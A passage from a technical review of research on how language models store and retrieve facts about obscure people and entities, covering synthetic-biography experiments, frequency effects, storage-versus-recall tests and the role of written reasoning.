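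A model can also learn to associate some attributes with a name but not others. When each person's biography appeared in five wordings, with the full name in every sentence but the sentences always in the same order, a probe near the start of the biography predicted the employer with 98.1% accuracy and the employer's city with 58.8%. The employer determines the city and always came before it, so the model could learn the city as a fact about the company. Such a model may give the wrong city when asked where the person works, even though its representation of the name is otherwise rich.

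### Help from well-documented people

Many obscure people have only one short biography online, but a model may still learn to answer questions about them if its training data describes other people in several ways. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by adding another 100,000 invented people, whom they called celebrities, to the training data, each with five shuffled wordings. They fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities and tested it on the original group, whose biographies had not changed. Accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

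The model seems to learn from the celebrities to store facts under a person's name, and then does the same for everyone else. Text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the extra data has to resemble the biographies. Adding questions about half of the people to the original training data also helped. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with one biography per person.

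Real models train on a lot of varied text about famous people, so they probably benefit in the same way. Having only one source about an obscure person may then be less of a handicap than one would expect from the 9.7% result. However, the model in this experiment saw the biographies of the less documented people many times, whereas a real model may see the only page about an obscure person once or twice.

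### From general statistics to individual people

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used similar biographies to follow learning over time. The researchers trained their standard model, which has eight layers and 44 million parameters, on biographies of 64,000 people. They generated a new biography each time a person came up, with the sentences in random order and the person's full name in every sentence. For each person, they held back 5 of the 25 templates for every attribute, so the model could not do well on the test by reciting training sentences.

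They measured the model's loss on the attributes, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct value. A model that knows which values are possible but nothing about individuals can at best achieve a loss equal to the entropy of those values. For a person's major, with 100 equally likely options, this is

ln 100 ≈ 4.6

A lower loss means that the model knows something about particular people.

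The model reached this no-knowledge level very quickly and stayed there for a long time. It began to link people to their attributes only after this plateau. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The same pattern appeared in models with up to 400 million parameters and in one that used a recurrent design instead of attention.

During the plateau, the model makes the kind of error that later models make on unfamiliar names. It can complete "is a native of" with a plausible city, but its choice doesn't depend on the person.

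During the plateau, the loss hardly changed, but the model attended more and more to the person's name when predicting an attribute. To test whether this mattered, Zucchet and colleagues saved a model at different stages of training, then trained a new model from scratch while forcing it to use the saved model's attention weights. Weights from later in the plateau made the new model learn faster, and weights from after the plateau removed the plateau. Weights from the first 500 to 1,000 steps were worse than untrained ones, probably because the saved model was attending mainly to the words that indicate the type of attribute.

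Their explanation depends on how training adjusts the parameters. When the model predicts a wrong birthplace, training sends a correction back along the connections that carried information forward. If the final position hardly attends to the name, little of the correction reaches the MLPs that process the name, so they learn slowly. On this account, enrichment can't develop until the final position learns to attend to the name.

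Yu and colleagues found the opposite order in Pythia, with attention improving only after the MLPs. The two results are compatible because Zucchet and colleagues measured which tokens the attention heads attend to, while Yu and colleagues measured whether the heads' output favors the correct answer. A head that already attends to "Asprey" cannot copy "London" from it until the MLPs have learned to add it there. The Pythia experiment would therefore show attention improving late even if the heads had learned much earlier which tokens to attend to.

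### Uneven exposure

In real text, some people appear far more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this by choosing the i-th person with a probability proportional to

i^(−α)

With α = 0, everyone is equally common, and a higher α makes the people at the top of the list more common. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the number of people. When a small group of people appears often, the model learns sooner how to connect names to answers. But the rest then appear less often, so the model takes longer to learn their facts after the plateau.

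Training first on a small group of people and then on everyone avoids much of this trade-off. With 128,000 people, this schedule reached 94.9% accuracy. A model trained on only 83,000 people learned them almost perfectly but would score 63.3% on the full group.

Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much exposure a fact needs. Of 128,000 people, 8,000 were eight times as likely to appear in training as the others. After 16,000 training steps of 128 biographies each, the model had seen about 89 biographies of each frequent person and 11 of each other person. It was confident and correct about the frequent people but only about 50% accurate on the rest. Further training on the less frequent people raised their accuracy to nearly 70%. These numbers will not carry over directly to large models, which have far more capacity but also far more to learn. But the effect of exposure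 is clear, because the two groups differed in nothing else that should matter.

### Confident errors about new people

The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people whose biographies it had never seen. Their attributes are random, so the model cannot work them out from the name. Its average loss on them is

H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

where H(p) is the entropy of the possible values, which is the no-knowledge level, and D(p ‖ q) measures how far the model's prediction q is from the true distribution p. The second term is zero only if the model ignores the name and spreads its probability over all the values as it should.

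During the plateau, the loss on new people stayed at the no-knowledge level. It rose above that level soon after the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data, because the model had started to make confident predictions about people it knew nothing about. It was still less confident about new people than about those it had seen, so its confidence partly distinguishes the two groups.

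Learning to enrich known names therefore seems to make a model respond to unknown ones too. This is probably because a new name resembles some of the names the model has stored, so the MLPs add those people's attributes. The representation would then contain many attributes, all of them wrong. This still counts as weak enrichment, but it differs from the nearly empty readings that Tuomi obtained for invented inventors. Zucchet and colleagues did not examine the representations or determine which known people influence the predictions for a new one.

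Fine-tuning the model on new people made its performance on the original people collapse within a few hundred steps, when it had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people only partly prevented this. Attention hardly changed, and a small network with a single MLP and no attention showed the same behavior, so the new facts were probably overwriting old associations in the MLPs. More training on rare people from the original data did not cause a collapse.

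### Frequency and model size

Researchers cannot control so precisely how often a model sees real subjects in training, but they can count the documents that mention them. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched several training datasets for documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. People who could consult a relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so those questions were not harder in themselves.

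They also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. This is good evidence that the documents cause the higher accuracy. The document counts are noisy, since only about 60% of the documents checked by hand contained useful information.

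Around the same time, Mallen and colleagues found that models recall facts reliably only for popular entities, as Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Predictable Confabulations*. Their own study combines frequency with model size. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. They used the number of works about a topic in OpenAlex, an index of scholarly publications, as the topic's frequency. This number ranged from 32 for preventing school dropout in rural areas to about 1.2 million for climate change.

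For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works and σ, as in KEEN's formula, keeps the score between 0 and 1. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores. Size alone accounts for 42%, and frequency adds another 18 points.

The two coefficients give an exchange rate between size and frequency. If a topic is ten times rarer, P has to grow by a factor of

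10^(0.46/1.48) ≈ 2

to keep the score the same. A model would therefore need roughly twice as many parameters. High scores on the rarest topics are much further off. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Either figure is far outside the range of models behind the formula.

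The smallest models' errors resemble guesses from representations that contain little information about the subject. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and it used "Smith" in every topic. Larger models recalled less-cited work. The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

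But naming ten papers on a topic differs from answering a question about a named subject, because the model can choose the papers it remembers best and no single answer is correct. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data and did not examine the models' internal states. They found that recall improves with model size and frequency. This would be expected if larger models enriched more subjects, but better extraction could produce the same pattern.

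### The subject's frequency or the answer's

Subjects that are common in training text often have common answers. France appears in more text than Bhutan, and Paris in more than Thimphu. If a model does better on questions about France, the cause could be stronger enrichment, which gives it a richer representation of France, or it could just be that "Paris" is an easier word to produce.

Wang and Bagci (2026) provide a way to separate the two for capital cities in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*. They damaged eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways, including random noise and the pruning and quantization methods that developers use to shrink models. For each model, they measured how often the damaged versions still named each country's capital, using only the countries (up to 78) for which the undamaged model had answered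 every question correctly. They took word counts from Dolma.

Capitals with more common names survived longer. With the country's frequency held constant, the correlation between the capital's frequency and its survival was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the model. With the capital's frequency held constant, the correlation for the country was between −0.22 and 0.18, so the subject's popularity had no consistent effect of its own. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, that capital was more common than the correct one in 62% to 100% of cases.

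This is a serious problem for studies that rely on the subject's popularity alone. Cheang and colleagues, for example, found far more unassociated errors for people with few page views. But the parents and spouses of famous people are probably mentioned more often, so some of the difference could come from how often the answers are mentioned.

The subject's frequency may still matter for learning. Wang and Bagci tested only facts that the models already knew, so they excluded any fact a model had failed to learn because the subject was too rare. Countries are also a poor test of obscurity, because even the least mentioned country probably appears in far more text than Brenda Johnston does, and extra mentions may make little difference beyond a certain point. Finally, the damage was spread throughout the model, so a model could fail to name a rarely mentioned capital because its later layers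 no longer produced the name, even if the country's representation still contained it.

The invented biographies are better evidence about learning. Zucchet and colleagues assigned attributes at random, so frequent and infrequent people had equally common answers on average. The model still learned far less about the infrequent people, and answer frequency cannot explain that difference. However, every biography stated all six facts, so a person's name and facts always became more common together.

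In real text, a subject can be mentioned often but rarely appear with its facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a subject and its answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the frequency of either one alone no longer predicted accuracy. Merullo and colleagues' counts also suggest that joint occurrences matter more than mentions of the subject. Thin representations therefore probably result more from too little text connecting a subject to its facts than from too few mentions.

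## Whether facts about obscure subjects are missing or out of reach

A model may have a weak representation of an obscure subject because it never learned the facts, or because it learned them in a form that the subject's name alone does not retrieve. Studies that link accuracy to how often a subject appears in training data cannot distinguish these causes, since more text about a subject could improve either storage or retrieval. A model may be able to produce a stored fact if it reasons first, but it needs further training or an outside source for a fact it never learned.

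### Separate tests of storage and recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, including that the bassist Bobby Paterson co-founded the Scottish band Love and Money.

To test storage, the researchers gave each model the article's text up to where the answer appears, usually about 100 words, and asked it to continue. In a second version, a question replaced the unfinished last sentence. Each model answered eight times without written reasoning. The researchers counted a fact as stored if most of the gradable answers to either version were correct.

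To test recall, the researchers removed the passage and asked four questions. Two named the band and asked for the bassist, and two did the reverse. To pass, a model had to answer all four correctly most of the time. They ran this test with and without written reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer.

The table gives the percentage of facts with each outcome for some of the models.

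| Model | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Stored but not recalled | Not stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 57.1 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 28% of the facts directly, but facts it had not stored accounted for only about 7% of those failures, compared with 64% for Gemma 3 4B. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these figures no longer describe the strongest ones.

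### Rare facts in a large model

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most viewed and least viewed fifths of the articles. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

| | Most viewed | Least viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled when reasoning is allowed | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives direct recall of about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones, a gap of 24 points. If the model had stored rare facts as often as popular ones, the gap would shrink by only about 3 points. For this model and these facts, missing knowledge therefore explains only a small part of the worse recall for rare facts.

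Missing knowledge may still be the right explanation for smaller models. In ten of the 13 models, a subject's popularity made a much larger difference to recall than to storage. The exceptions were the Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. Most research on subject representations has used models of about this size, so missing knowledge could explain many of the thin representations in those studies.

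The recall figures also overstate how often a model fails to retrieve facts from an obscure name, because they include reverse questions. One such question gives Bobby Paterson's name and asks for his band. Answering it depends on the model's representation of Paterson, but the page views used are those of the band's article. Nearly every model did worse on reverse questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, and in the larger models 40% to 50% of all failures were on the reverse questions alone. The popularity gap for the original direction would better measure whether a model can retrieve facts from an obscure name.

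When Calderon and colleagues turned the questions into multiple choice, the reverse direction was about as easy as the original. They conclude that the models store the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. But the options for the question about Bobby Paterson include his band, "Love and Money", so a model can recall the band's bassist and check whether he matches the question. Success at multiple choice therefore does not show that the model can recall the band from Paterson's name.

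### What the passage adds

The storage test has a similar problem. The passage about Love and Money gives the year and city in which the band formed and names three other members. A model could produce "Bobby Paterson" from its representation of the singer James Grant, or from a memory of the article's wording, even if its representation of "Love and Money" contained nothing about Paterson. A model can therefore store a fact well and still enrich its subject weakly. Calderon and colleagues measured only the models' answers, so their results don't show what the subject representations contained.

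The models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on a single biography per person are an extreme case. They could recite the biographies, so they would probably pass this storage test, but they could rarely retrieve the facts from a name alone.

A passage may also help a model guess the answer. The researchers selected answers that should be hard to guess, and Gemma 3 1B passed the storage test for only 14.3% of the facts, so a weak model cannot guess most answers from the passages. A stronger model is likely to guess better. Testing it with passages about events after its training data ended would show how much better.

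Even the least viewed subjects in this study have Wikipedia articles, which developers probably include in training data. The 94.5% storage rate therefore may not apply to a person who appears only on a club's website.

Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. Nishida and colleagues found large losses when they changed the subject's name, although they tested mostly weaker models. One would expect this contrast if retrieval depends heavily on the name and much less on the wording around it.

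### How written reasoning could help

In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the models had failed to recall directly, but at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. The storage test may have missed some facts, and a model can sometimes infer a fact it never learned, but the difference is large enough to make their conclusion plausible.

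They also report that reasoning raises recall most for rare facts. In Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. The gain was larger for rare facts because there were more failures to correct. Reasoning corrected about 55% of the failures on rare facts and 73% of those on popular ones, so rare facts remained harder to reach.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two explanations for why reasoning helps with questions that need no logical steps. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and ran most of their experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

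Reasoning helps partly because it gives the model more computation, regardless of what the text contains. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates. With real reasoning, accuracy was 27.9% and 56.9%.

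Some of this gain may come from just switching reasoning on, because the model may have had more training in that mode. But repeating the filler sentence worked better than using it once, so the added length also helped. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit stopped growing at about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

The other explanation is that the model recalls related facts, which then help it recall the answer. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as a list with reasoning switched off. The list helped considerably more than meaningless text of similar length. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, for example, the model answered "Jitari Malla". Given a list of the first nine kings, it correctly answered Birendra. With filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

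Counting through a list of kings is a favorable case because the question asks for a position in a list, so the average results are better evidence that related facts help. When the model made several attempts at each question, it did much worse with filler than with real reasoning, and the related facts accounted for most of the difference.

Related facts could make up for weak enrichment in at least two ways. They may rebuild a context like the one in which the model learned the fact, as the Wikipedia passage does in the storage test. Or they may lead the model to write the subject's name again, so that its early layers process the name a second time. At this second mention, attention can draw on the question and the facts written so far, including any that came after the first mention and were therefore unavailable to it. Back-patching also uses the early layers a second time, but it requires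 a researcher to intervene.

Filler text cannot add depth in this way. In a standard transformer, the upper layers' results can return to the lower layers only through the tokens the model chooses to write, and here the researchers chose the tokens. The filler only adds positions where the model can compute in parallel. It still helps, which suggests that some failures have little to do with the early layers needing a second pass.

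Reasoning can also make errors worse. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the gap probably arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Inventing facts about an obscure person while reasoning may therefore lead a model to a wrong answer.

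*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models do not by default reason in the way that best retrieves facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve their reasoning on factual questions.

### Partial cues and further training

Some smaller models can also reach facts that they fail to produce at first. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them finish it. In English, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on questions whose answers had at least two tokens.

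But the cue gives away information. Someone asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may guess Paris if told that the name starts with "P". To control for this, Sok and colleagues also gave each model a wrong start of the same type, such as the start of another city's name, to which the model assigned about the same probability. They used only questions where the correct start was not among the model's leading candidates. The models continued the correct start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

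If a model always preferred the correct start when it had stored the fact and otherwise chose at random, these results would mean it had stored the fact in 20% to 34% of cases. The real share could be higher or lower, since neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. But some of the facts seem to be stored, including ones the model was far from producing.

*Inside-Out* (2025) compared how well a model's internal states and its outputs separate correct answers from wrong ones. The internal states did better in every setting, by an average of 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Like multiple-choice questions, these tests give the model a candidate answer, which it may recognize even if it can't retrieve that answer from the subject's name.

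*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) is more useful here because it supplies no part of the answer. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for answering correctly without written reasoning, and removed test questions about any fact that was in the training questions. Accuracy on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, rose from 23.5% to 31.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 17.0% to 22.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. The models had learned none of the tested facts during this training, so Yang and colleagues conclude that it made stored facts easier to reach.

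Better guessing could also explain the gain. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of questions raised the two models to 29.5% and 22.1% on PopQA, which is most of the gain. Both methods may have taught the models which answers are likely in this dataset, such as common occupations. Reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, a harder set. It corrected the answers to only 6% to 13% of questions whose correct answer had not appeared in any of 128 samples before training.

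### Confident errors in smaller models

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about obscure subjects in *The Alignment Paradox*. They compared five open base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their chat versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They report that chat training made errors with at least 95% confidence 10 to 35 times as common, and that these errors were concentrated among less popular subjects.

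The exact figures are unreliable because the paper's tables are inconsistent. In one, chat training lowers Mistral-7B's overall accuracy from 52.3% to 41.6%, but in another it raises accuracy on both datasets. Confident errors become much more common in both tables, so that finding is more reliable.

Huang and colleagues argue that when a model makes a confident error, its internal state usually does not contain the correct answer. They cite linear probes as support, but they trained these probes only to distinguish confident correct answers from confident errors. The probes did so with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.82, which does not show whether the correct answer is present.

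Their better evidence comes from vocabulary projection at the start of the answer. For confident errors on PopQA, the median rank of the correct answer's first token was 42 in Mistral-7B and 16 in Qwen3-8B. On TriviaQA, whose subjects are more familiar, the median ranks were 6 and 5. The researchers describe the PopQA answers as deeply buried, but rank 42 is within the top 0.2% of Mistral's vocabulary of 32,768 tokens. It would pass the 1% rule that Yu and colleagues used, although they applied it at the subject's name. As with that rule, a high rank may show only that the token suits the type of question, not that the model has the fact.

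These results do not contradict those of Calderon and colleagues. Gemma 3 12B had not stored about a third of the Wikipedia facts, and the models in *The Alignment Paradox* are close to it in size, so many of those models' errors on obscure subjects probably come from missing knowledge. But Huang and colleagues cannot say how many, because they did not test storage. They also took their projections from the answer position, so they cannot distinguish weak enrichment from failed extraction.

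### What a decisive test would measure

To settle the question, researchers would have to test whether the model stores each fact and measure the subject representation on the same questions. They would need an open model large enough to store many rare facts, preferably with public training data so they could check whether the training text contained each fact. They would choose obscure subjects about which the model gives wrong answers when run normally.

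The storage test would need controls for guessing and for other ways the model could reach the answer. One control would be to replace the band's name throughout the passage with an invented one. If the model still answered "Bobby Paterson", it could not have retrieved that answer from the band's real name.

The researchers would then measure whether the representation of the name contains the correct answer, both when the question stands alone and when it follows the passage. Calderon and colleagues' questions about Love and Money suit this comparison because both versions end with the band's name, so in the longer version the model can draw on the whole passage when it processes the name.

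Finally, researchers would take the vector at the band's name in the longer prompt and patch it into the standalone question at an early or middle layer. If the original vector lacked the answer, the patched one corrected the error, and a vector for another band with its own passage did not, then weak enrichment probably caused the error, even though the model had stored the fact. If the original vector already contained the answer, the error would be an extraction error. If the passage helped but the patched vector did not, the answer probably came through other words in the passage.

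Even a successful patch would not show whether the early MLPs had added information about Paterson at the band's name or attention had copied it there from "James Grant". Cancelling the early MLP outputs at the band's name in the longer prompt would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

The same test could use written reasoning instead of the passage. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a related experiment that patched vectors from a model's reasoning into a run where the model answered directly. On average, 17% of the vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B led to the correct answer. Those vectors came from late layers and may already have contained the answer, so a test of enrichment would have to patch earlier layers at the subject's name.
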